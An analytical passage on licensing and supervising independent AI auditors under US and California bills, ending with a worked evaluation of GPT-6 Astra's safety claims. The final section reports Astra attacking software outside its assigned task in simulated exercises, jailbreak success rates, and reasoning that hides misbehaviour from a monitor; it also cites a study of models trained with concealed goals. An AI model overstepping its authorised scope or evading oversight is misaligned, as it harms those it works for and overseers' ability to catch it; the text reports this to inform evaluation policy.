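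The Government Accountability Office could use its yearly reports on the assessor market to warn Congress that the market depends on one or two firms. The reports would not cover whether any IVO's findings were right.

The bill would give the Under Secretary one good tool for that, the power to order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This resembles the backchecks in Gujarat, but those were routine, whereas the bill leaves the use of this power entirely to the Under Secretary. Regulations should set a minimum share of assessments to be rechecked and require a different team to do the rechecking.

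### The bill in December 2026

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November, and that the parts of his AI package could be combined for a floor vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The bill was being rewritten in late November. The July version would have barred states from imposing new transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting obligations on AI developers. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, names the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary that would let states keep stronger rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new text was not yet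 public ten days later, so the licensing rules may change too.

Like Gottheimer's bill, it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January. Ted Lieu, who will help lead the new Democratic majority in the House, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). Some audit requirement looks more likely than it did in July, but President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and can veto a bill.

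### Registers, guidelines and a single body

California has enacted two laws on AI assessors, SB 813 and AB 1405. The wording of the federal FRONTIER Act's licensing rules probably came from SB 813 as introduced in 2025. That version had the state attorney general approve private certifiers on the basis of a plan, and revoke approval if the plan was misleading, the certifier lost its independence or technology made its methods obsolete. Developers could choose whether to seek a certificate, which would have helped them in lawsuits over injuries. Legislators later amended the bill, so the 2025 version is not a guide to the law in force.

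AB 1405 began as a more modest proposal for a public register. The 2025 bill required anyone auditing an AI system under a state law to enrol with a state agency, and allowed the public to report auditors' misconduct to that agency. It also restricted auditors from taking jobs with companies they had recently audited. An agency can run such a register without knowing much about AI, because it doesn't have to judge an auditor's competence to enrol them, but customers may mistake enrolment for evidence of competence.

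The VET AI Act, a US Senate bill by the Democrat John Hickenlooper and the Republican Shelley Moore Capito, starts a step earlier. It would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for companies and outside assessors to test and verify AI systems. An advisory committee would recommend criteria for certifying assessors, and NIST would study how many competent assessors exist and what they lack. This process is slow and would require nothing of developers, but its order is sensible, because an agency can't examine applicants before it knows what a competent applicant should be able to do.

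Other proposals would replace the market with a single industry-funded body. The usual model is FINRA, a private non-profit that oversees stockbrokers in the United States. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must generally join it and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

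An AI version of FINRA could pay better salaries than a government agency, and developers could not choose a lenient assessor. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have five or ten, so the largest developer could easily provide a third of the budget and would expect some influence in return. A fixed formula for fees and a board made up mostly of outsiders would help but wouldn't remove the problem.

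Giving a private body power over companies also raises a constitutional question in the United States. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that a brokerage, Alpine Securities, was likely to succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If courts took the same view of an AI body, a public agency would have to review that body's most serious decisions before they took effect, and would need staff who understood them.

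The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit assessors and channel money to them. It argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. This overlooks the government institutes but describes private assessment well. A clearinghouse would separate assessors from developers and, unlike a single testing body, leave room for several competing teams.

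| Scheme | What admission shows about the assessor | Must developers take part? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance | Nothing, as there is no licence | Yes | The developer picks an auditor whom nobody inspects |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy | The agency approved its independence and its plan | Yes | The agency can't judge whether the plan is adequate |
| SB 813 as introduced | The attorney general approved its plan | No | The same, and developers can stay out |
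| AB 1405 as introduced | It has enrolled and accepted certain duties | Only where another law requires an audit | No test of skill |
| VET AI Act | Nothing yet; criteria would follow | No | Slow and voluntary |
| Single body on the FINRA model | Not applicable, as the body does the work or sets the rules | Yes, if the law requires membership | Depends on a few large members |

### Judging assessors without assessing models

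Under the competence principle, an agency should license an assessor only for work whose quality the agency can judge, though it need not be able to do all of that work itself. Accreditation bodies approve thousands of laboratories without repeating most of their tests. They rely partly on proficiency testing, in which a laboratory analyses samples whose contents the organiser already knows. If a laboratory fails to find the lead in a sample of contaminated water, even an official who isn't a chemist can see that the laboratory isn't competent.

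An agency could test AI auditors in a similar way, by giving every applicant for a licence a set of models, some of which had been tampered with. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. If the agency used 20 models, half of them tampered with, an applicant that guessed would classify 16 or more correctly only about 0.6% of the time. One that was right about each model 90% of the time would reach that score in about 96% of attempts.

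Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and applicants would learn to look for the kinds the agency tends to plant. The agency would have to keep changing the test, probably with help from researchers who don't work for any applicant. It would still learn more from the test than from a written plan.

There is no such test for adequacy, because nobody knows developers' true levels of catastrophic risk and so nobody could check whether applicants had sorted them correctly. No agency today could therefore establish that every element of a plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation, however many experts it hired. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), AI companies and outside evaluators agree that the science is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as intended. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford,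 said that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to several interacting agents.

The Under Secretary could solve most of this problem by making a more modest finding and licensing an assessor only for a defined scope, such as checking release records or searching for concealed goals, after it has passed a practical test in that work. In the pathogen example, one firm might be licensed to audit whether the developer ran its biological tests, and another firm to re-run them. Neither would be licensed to declare the developer's precautions adequate.

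The agency would still need its own specialists, though far fewer than if it did every audit itself. Suppose ten developers each need a yearly compliance audit, and five of them need two further assessments a year. If each of these 20 engagements takes 24 person-months, as Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will, the auditors would need 40 full-time staff in total. The agency would need eight people to repeat a fifth of that work, and others to inspect files, investigate complaints and design the practical tests. It could manage with perhaps 20 to 30 staff, but they would have to be as good as the auditors they supervised.

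According to Fathom, a June discussion draft of the legislation gave the licensing to CAISI. The July bill gave it instead to the Under Secretary, whose office does not exist yet. The new office would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules, including minimum requirements for assessments. It could write decent rules on conflicts of interest in that time, but it is much less likely to settle which assessment methods are valid.

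### What inspectors find in company audits

Accounting has the longest record of this kind of supervision. After Enron and other scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the private firms that audit listed companies. Firms must register with the board and follow its auditing standards. Its inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other active firms at least every three years. They read the working papers of selected audits and question the audit team. The board can fine a firm, restrict its business, bar individuals or revoke the firm's registration. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a levy, and the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget.

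The inspectors found that in 34% of the audits they examined in 2021, the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The share rose to 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. The four largest firms did better, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors pick many audits for their high risk. A company's accounts may also be correct even when the audit was deficient.

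The result is still sobering, because these firms follow detailed standards in a profession more than a century old and know that an inspector may read their files. Frontier AI auditors have less settled methods and, so far, no inspector, so their work is unlikely to be better and any deficiencies would currently go undetected.

We can't judge from the deficiency rates whether inspection works, because they don't show how bad audits would be without it. The accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux made a better comparison in a 2016 paper, using the fact that some foreign governments allowed the PCAOB to inspect auditors of companies listed in the United States while others refused. He found that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries didn't allow inspection at random, so other differences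 between them may explain part of the gap, but the result is consistent with the Gujarat experiment.

Leaks by PCAOB staff have also undermined its inspections. From 2015 to 2017, a board employee and former employees whom KPMG had hired gave people at the accounting firm confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then went back over some of those audits and improved the paperwork. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on internal exams. An AI supervisor would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the firms it inspected, so leaks would be a serious risk. It should choose what to recheck only after the auditor has signed and handed over a fixed copy of its files.

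Supervision would also have to be faster. The PCAOB inspects finished audits and often publishes its report more than a year after the auditor signed. By then a frontier model may no longer be on sale. But a supervisor of AI auditors would have perhaps 20 engagements a year, so it could inspect part of every one soon after the work was done.

The comparison supports supervising compliance audits more strongly than supervising adequacy assessments. A PCAOB inspector knows how much evidence the standards require and can check whether the auditor gathered it. An inspector of compliance audits could likewise check whether the auditor found the logs for all three biological tests. But inspectors have no agreed standard for judging whether an IVO has done enough to assess adequacy.

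A supervisor also needs political protection. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. A new AI supervisor with a few dozen staff, overseeing some of the world's richest companies, would be easier to abolish than the PCAOB.

### Separating findings from political choices

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that licensing can protect technical findings from politics. Officials would set the standard by deciding how much risk to allow, and independent organisations would measure the risk against that standard. He says this could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" that politicians have to make.

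Scholl calls this insulation fanciful. Vaccines are safe, he writes, but the facts have not protected them from politics, and Freedman offers no way to prevent the same thing from happening to AI tests.

Freedman and Scholl are partly talking about different things. Freedman is right that the person who measures a risk should not also choose how much of it the public must accept. This protects a finding while the assessor is writing it. Scholl's vaccine example mostly concerns what happens later, when people reject a sound finding because they dislike its consequences. No licensing scheme can prevent that. But officials can also put political pressure on the assessor directly. An Under Secretary who wants a popular model released could threaten a strict assessor's licence, or choose the expert panel that will review it. Fixed terms for officials, published reasons for every revocation and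 a right of appeal would make this harder.

The separation also depends on the government defining what counts as "safe enough." Fathom prefers standards that do this over standards that only specify how to measure safety. The FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk standard leaves the definition to the IVO, so Freedman's argument is a good reason to change the standard, whether or not one supports licensing.

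Fathom has moved some way towards Scholl's other objection, that competing assessors would do the minimum. It would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and it concedes that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary schemes better than compulsory ones. It leaves open whether there should be one assessor or several. For the pathogen claim, a sensible compromise would be to license several teams, which would compete for research grants and for a good record in rechecks, and to have a public body assign the audits. Scholl's objection would still apply to the FRONTIER Act, under which each developer would choose its own IVO.

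Fathom also insists that an IVO should test the model itself, not merely confirm that a developer keeps its promises, and compares this to an independent crash test. Re-running the tests is better than reading about them. But engineers agreed beforehand on the speed, barrier and sensor-equipped dummy used in a car crash test, while many catastrophic risks from AI have no comparable standard test yet.

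### Conditions for a scheme worth having

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) supports outside assessment in principle but warns lawmakers not to assume that any scheme will be adequate. CDT writes that a poorly designed scheme could miss the most consequential ways AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most. Effective assessment therefore has to cover the right risks as well as produce sound measurements. CDT adds that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most.

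CDT's example of a failure is New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which requires a yearly bias audit. CDT thinks the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, so employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to their software. When researchers checked 391 employers in the city, they found audit reports from just 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell whether they had.

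The FRONTIER Act avoids this mistake, since computing power, revenue and spending decide who is covered, and an official can check all three. But it has a narrower version of the problem, because a developer's own framework would define what the compliance auditor checks, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary has yet to write. A developer that promised only one weak biological test could pass its audit every year. The minimum requirements should therefore name the tests that every framework must include, at least for risks where a valid test exists. The Under Secretary should review those requirements whenever a new model makes one of the tests too easy.

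## Wording the attestation and fixing its legal effect

A licensed auditor can undermine careful work by reporting that "the model is safe". The statement doesn't specify a model version, kind of harm, user or date, so no evidence could establish it. Readers will also assume it covers things the auditor never examined.

### What the document should state

NTIA calls disclosure of an audit's scope and method critical, because readers otherwise can't compare audits or judge how far to trust them. The table gives invented example entries for an attestation that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen.

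| Item | Example | Wrong assumption it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version and configuration | Version 4.2, weights unchanged since 3 March; refusals removed; web search on; no biological design software | The finding covers later versions or other tools |
| Claim | The model raises novices' success rate in 12 listed laboratory steps by no more than five percentage points | The finding covers experts, or every pathogen |
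| Criterion | The five-point limit, which a public authority set on 10 January | The auditor picked the limit after seeing the results |
| Access given and refused | Given: the unfiltered model for eight weeks, test logs, nine interviews. Refused: training data | The auditor saw everything |
| Methods | A trial with 200 volunteers; a re-run of a fifth of the company's own tests | The auditor repeated every test |
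| Confidence | Limited assurance | The auditor proved the claim |
| Payment | $2 million from an industry levy; a public body drew the auditor by lot | The company chose and paid the auditor |
| Expiry | 3 September | The finding is permanent |
| Voiding events | Further training, a new tool, release of the weights, a better way of prompting, or evidence that the company misled the auditor | The finding holds until September whatever happens |

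The confidence entry depends on the trial's numbers. Suppose 12 of the 100 volunteers with the model completed the steps, against 10 of the 100 without it. The difference is two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +11. This result gives no good reason to think the model breaks the five-point limit, but it can't show that the model stays within it either. Even if exactly 10% of each group had succeeded, each group would have needed about 280 volunteers to bring the top of the interval below five points.

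Current legislation requires less detail. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists seven things that a compliance audit report must contain, including the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Illinois' SB 315 has nearly the same list, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a California bill. Neither list requires the auditor to name model versions, say who paid, set an expiry date or record what the developer refused to show. The federal bill does require IVOs, the licensed assessors of adequacy, to record limits on their access, so Congress could easily extend that duty to compliance auditors.

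The FRONTIER Act relies on the IVO to notice when a favourable finding no longer holds, and gives it seven days to tell the government and the developer. Developers usually know first when a model changes, so the attestation should oblige them to report any change to the IVO. The bill requires developers to publish the regular reports but not these corrections, so a favourable finding could stay on a company's website after the IVO had withdrawn it.

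### Rewriting "the model is safe"

An auditor could replace the sentence with a finding of fact: "Version 4.2, with its refusals removed, answered 31% of our 400 virology questions correctly on 12 March." This form is right when nobody has set a threshold, or when readers can draw their own conclusions. It leaves interpretation to them, which is a drawback if most don't know whether 31% is high.

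If there is a threshold but the evidence is thin, the auditor can give a limited-assurance conclusion: "Nothing in our eight-week trial led us to believe that version 4.2 raises novices' success rate by more than five percentage points." The less work an auditor does, the easier it is to write such a sentence honestly, because less work turns up less evidence. The attestation therefore has to describe the work next to the conclusion, not in an appendix.

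A qualified opinion suits a problem that the reader can separate from the rest of the auditor's findings. An auditor might write, "In our opinion, the company ran every biological test that its framework requires in the year to 30 June, except that it has no log of one test before the May release." If the company made four releases and each required three tests, the opinion still covers eleven of the twelve tests.

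If the missing evidence could reverse the answer, the auditor should issue a disclaimer: "The company did not give us a version of the model without its refusals. We express no conclusion on whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen." The auditor should publish the disclaimer, because otherwise a developer could refuse access without leaving a public record. If the auditor has found that the claim is false, the report should say so instead of using any of these forms.

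Legislators can also require a statement that no assessor could honestly sign. The FRONTIER Act would have the IVO's lead assessor certify that the report "is accurate and does not omit any material information". An assessor can't know what a developer has hidden, so the assessor should certify only that the report includes all the material information they know. A June 2026 version of California's SB 813 would have considered whether an IVO could verify that a model "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk, but an assessor can only forecast whether the model will maintain it.

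### Publication and redaction

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could black out trade secrets, security details, their "risk-prevention mechanisms" and anything whose release would endanger the public or national security, but they would have to describe and justify each redaction. Some of these exceptions are necessary, since a report on the pathogen claim might otherwise reveal which questions get past the filters. But the exception for risk-prevention mechanisms is so broad that a developer could use it to hide the finding that a filter fails, when only the details of how it fails need to be hidden.

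The Justice Department or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction in an IVO report as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. The bill creates no such procedure for compliance audits. Journalists couldn't obtain the redacted material through a freedom-of-information request, because the bill exempts the IVO reports and supporting papers that the government receives.

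Most people will read only the summary of a compliance audit. The developer has to publish one, but the bill doesn't say who writes it. The bill bans knowingly false statements in developers' transparency reports, but not in these summaries. Although general laws against deceiving customers might still apply, it would be simpler to have the auditor write the summary.

The auditor should also comment on the redactions. A policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would have evaluators say publicly whether a developer's redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. A useful comment would be blunt. For example, "a reader of the public version would think better of these safeguards than we do" tells the public something important without revealing what was redacted.

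### What may follow from an attestation

An attestation may have no legal effect. Audits under the White House accord have none, because the accord names no agency to supervise compliance and creates no government certification process, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. A company that receives a bad report faces only embarrassment and perhaps questions from its board. Giving attestations no legal effect is a reasonable starting point while audit methods are immature, because it limits the damage a mistaken report can do.

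A government could also refuse to buy a model that lacks an attestation. As a buyer, it can ask for exactly what it needs. A public laboratory might require evidence about how a model behaves with its own software, and it would suffer much of the harm if it asked for too little. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for their own purchases. Such rules can create demand for good audits, but they don't protect the public from models sold only to private customers.

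An attestation has a much stronger legal effect if a developer needs it to release a model. Dario Amodei argued in June 2026 that frontier models, like aircraft, should have to be tested and audited, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail to meet high safety standards. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test models for dangers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

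A law can require an assessor's report before a model is released, or it can also require that the report reach a favourable conclusion. If it requires only a report, the assessor can still issue a disclaimer, and an official can decide what to do about it. If it requires a favourable conclusion, the assessor is in effect deciding whether the model is released, and will come under pressure to find that the model meets the standard. Requiring a favourable conclusion is acceptable only when the standard is a measurable limit that a public authority has set.

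### Protection from lawsuits

The most disputed effect is protection from liability. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 offered what the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". If a state-approved private body had certified an AI model or application, and the certificate was valid when the harm occurred, the defendant could use it as a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct.

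Supporters wanted standards that independent experts could update quickly, and thought legal clarity would help people adopt AI. The scheme was also voluntary, so it needed to reward developers for opening their records to an assessor. The shield was a large reward, but the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet still opposed the bill for other reasons, such as its vague criteria.

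The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) sets out the case against the liability shield. In one of its examples, a company buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can't recover damages from the fleet's owner or the software company. The shield would also give the fleet's owner a reason not to investigate, because evidence that it knew of the danger might help prove intent. The committee also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

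The shield could weaken safety. Suppose a $10 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It would save $25 million a year in expected damages, so a developer that had to pay for accidents would buy it. A developer with a certificate would save nothing, so it would have no financial reason to buy the precaution unless the certifier required it. The shield would make less difference for a pandemic, because the damages could far exceed what any developer could pay, and the threat of a lawsuit is therefore a weak incentive even without the shield.

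The best argument probably comes from Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, which pointed out that courts already consider whether a defendant followed good industry standards. The developer can cite the certifier's standards if they are good, but the victim should not lose the case because of poor ones.

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence. This would have helped developers far less than the defence, because people who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness anyway. By June 2026 the bill instead set up a state commission to write standards for AI audits. Under that version, failing to meet one of the standards would not by itself create liability.

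Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that neither law requires companies to have an audit to do business in California, but that under one of them an audit can help reduce liability for harm. This protection seems much weaker than the original shield, though courts may have to decide how much weight to give an audit.

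A sensible rule would let a developer use an attestation in court only as evidence of the fact it covers. An audit finding that a developer ran all three biological tests would be evidence that it ran them, but not that its filters were good enough. A developer that had misled the auditor should get no benefit from the attestation. Where a law makes audits compulsory, developers need no reward for taking part, so the main argument for a shield no longer applies. The FRONTIER Act therefore gives them no shield.

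### When the auditor is wrong

The bill would bar victims of a catastrophe from suing a licensed IVO that had assessed the model, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. Even then, they would need clear and convincing evidence, and they would lose if the IVO had followed its legal duties and the regulations. If a model caused a $2 billion cyberattack that injured nobody, the victims could recover nothing from the IVO, even if it had deliberately falsified its report.

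Some protection is reasonable. A small assessor can't pay for the damage from a pandemic or insure against it, and unlimited liability would drive careful firms out or lead them to disclaim everything. But near-total immunity removes much of the reason to be careful. The bill would also protect the auditors whose statements are hardest to check while giving no immunity to compliance auditors, whose statements are the easiest to check.

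A cap on damages would be better. If an auditor could owe up to ten times a $2 million fee for negligence, a careless audit with a 10% chance of exposure would carry an expected cost of $2 million. That exceeds the $500,000 the careless auditor saved in the earlier example. This cap would be too low if the developer could also choose its auditor, since the loss in that example had to exceed $100 million. Damages for deliberate falsehood should have no cap.

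Liability also requires a statement that someone can prove false. A court can determine whether the company ran three tests. It would struggle to judge whether an IVO was wrong to say that a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, because one disaster doesn't prove that the risk was too high beforehand.

### From a private finding to a government order

An assessor may discover a danger that can't wait for the next report. The FRONTIER Act sets out a route from such a finding to an order that restricts the model:

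| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referral | The IVO | 72 hours after its determination | The model fails the bill's risk standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Provisional order | The Secretary of Commerce | Lapses after 45 days at most | A preliminary determination, with notice and a chance to fix the problem first unless the danger is too urgent |
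| Hearing | The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary names | The developer applies within 10 days; a decision follows within 30 | The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order |
| Final order | The Secretary | Lapses after 90 days; renewable on a new finding | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| Court review | The federal district court in Washington, then the appeals court | Expedited | The court may overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful |

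Suppose an IVO finds that customers can switch off the filters on version 4.2 and get usable instructions for a pathogen. It must refer the matter within three days of deciding that the risk is imminent. The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", with no minimum probability. An IVO could also postpone the deadline by postponing its decision.

The Secretary could then suspend the model at once. If the developer applied for a hearing on the tenth day, the decision might come on the fortieth. The Secretary would then have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed, and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Together, the two orders could restrict the model for up to 135 days before the first renewal, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals.

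At the hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order, a point emphasized in the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The developer's position is weaker in court, because the judge decides whether the Secretary acted reasonably and lawfully, not whether the model was dangerous. Courts also could not review a provisional order until a final one existed, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken provisional order could therefore keep a model off the market for six weeks with no ordinary court review, which is a serious harm but a shorter one than an open-ended ban.

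The IVO can only refer a matter to the Secretary and ask for a suspension order to be considered. The Secretary may decline, or may act without a referral. This rightly leaves the political judgment to an accountable official, who may have to weigh the danger against the harm of cutting off hospitals that depend on the model. It should also make assessors more willing to raise concerns, because a firm that could shut down a product itself might wait until it was certain.

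The Secretary could ignore a referral. The bill requires notice to Congress within three days of an order but no explanation for a decision not to issue one. State attorneys general who had opted in would still have the referral. Congress could fix this by requiring written reasons whenever the Secretary declines to act.

This route would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models in June, would not be available for that purpose. An official who cited another ground, such as foreign access to the technology, might still be able to use them.

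### Signs that people are reading too much into an attestation

A regulator, customer or journalist can often spot the problem without technical knowledge:

- An advertisement calls the model "certified safe", while the auditor wrote that nothing had come to light in an eight-week trial.
- A company cites the attestation without a version number, or after the expiry date.
- A contract or insurance policy requires "an audited model" and doesn't say which claim the auditor must have checked.
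- People treat an auditor's registration as the state's approval. Auditors registered in California must display their registration number in advertisements for covered audits, but the June version of SB 813 put the warning that the state endorses no AI system on a government website, where few customers will look.
- An official argues that a model must be safe because no IVO has referred it to the Secretary.
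- A business that uses the model stops investigating complaints because the developer has a certificate, like the fleet owner in the Senate committee's example.
- Nobody at the company can say what result would have led the auditor to refuse to sign.

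## A worked example: the claims made for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September 2026. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities, the level above "High" in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first and OpenAI kept the model's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

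Those statements, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contain dozens of claims. These eight, in paraphrase, cover most of what a regulator would want to know:

1. Cyber capability: Astra reaches the Critical level.
2. Refusals: the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.
3. Scope: Astra stays within its authorised task better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
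4. Monitoring: OpenAI can still monitor the model's reasoning, though less well than before.
5. Biology: Astra may help novices, but does not reach the Critical level.
6. Security: new requirements were in place before OpenAI resumed its largest training run.
7. Compliance: OpenAI kept to its Preparedness Framework.
8. Adequacy: the remaining risk is low enough for release.

### The Critical cyber level

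A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems without human help. It also counts if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a hardened target when given only a general goal. This definition is clearer than most criteria in the field, although an assessor would have to decide what "many" and "hardened" mean.

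Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws during it.

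A private evaluator, Irregular, also tested the model before release, partly on ordinary commercial software with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase in cyber capability and thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security". Business partners normally thank each other this way, but it is odd for an auditor to do so.

The best outside evidence came three months after the release, on 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave the models only an objective. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in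 five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and the network was smaller and tidier than most real ones. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without having to break into them first. This matters because OpenAI's criterion requires an attack from start to finish, and the error removed part of the start.

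AISI can therefore attest that Astra, with its safeguards off, took control of this network by itself. This strongly supports the Critical designation but doesn't quite establish it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today".

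A developer that declares its own model dangerous accepts delays and restrictions, though it also advertises the model's power. Outside checks are probably more useful when a developer rates its model just below a threshold.

### Refusals in the public version

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the public version as limited to defensive work, such as reviewing code, and blocked from creating exploits. OpenAI's main figure is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests use prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

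The figure measures something narrower than the claim. The jailbreak tests in the system card leave out the filters around the public product, which probably block many requests the model itself would answer. But an attacker can also try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that refuses one wording may refuse the next, so the true chance could be much lower. Still, a refusal rate per request clearly can't support the word "refuses" without a qualification.

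OpenAI says outsiders took part in its red-teaming (testing by simulated attackers). To attest to the claim, an assessor would need to attack the product customers use, with permission to keep trying after OpenAI's systems flag the account.

### Two tests that rank the models in opposite order

OpenAI has a good deal of evidence that Astra respects limits. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding system, outside the assigned target. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

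AISI's test before the release suggested the opposite. AISI put the models in simulated security exercises and recorded whether they attacked software outside the task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, so the test does not show how often the released product would do the same, or whether the classifiers would have stopped the attacks. The scenario was also designed to provoke the behaviour, and ordinary customers rarely set such tasks. Everything outside the model was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning. AISI calls this the main limitation of its results, though it thinks the model could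 possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is also hard to interpret, because the 29.2% counts completed attacks and so reflects skill as well as willingness. A weaker model might attempt an attack and fail. Still, AISI reports that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate than Sol. An assessor could honestly attest to the result of either test, but not to a general statement that Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within scope.

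AISI included "in simulations" in the title of its post. Help Net Security's headline left out that phrase and added "despite being told not to", which applies only to the runs with stricter instructions. In those runs, complete attacks happened occasionally.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. An auditor could check this by rescoring both models' runs with a monitor that sees only their actions.

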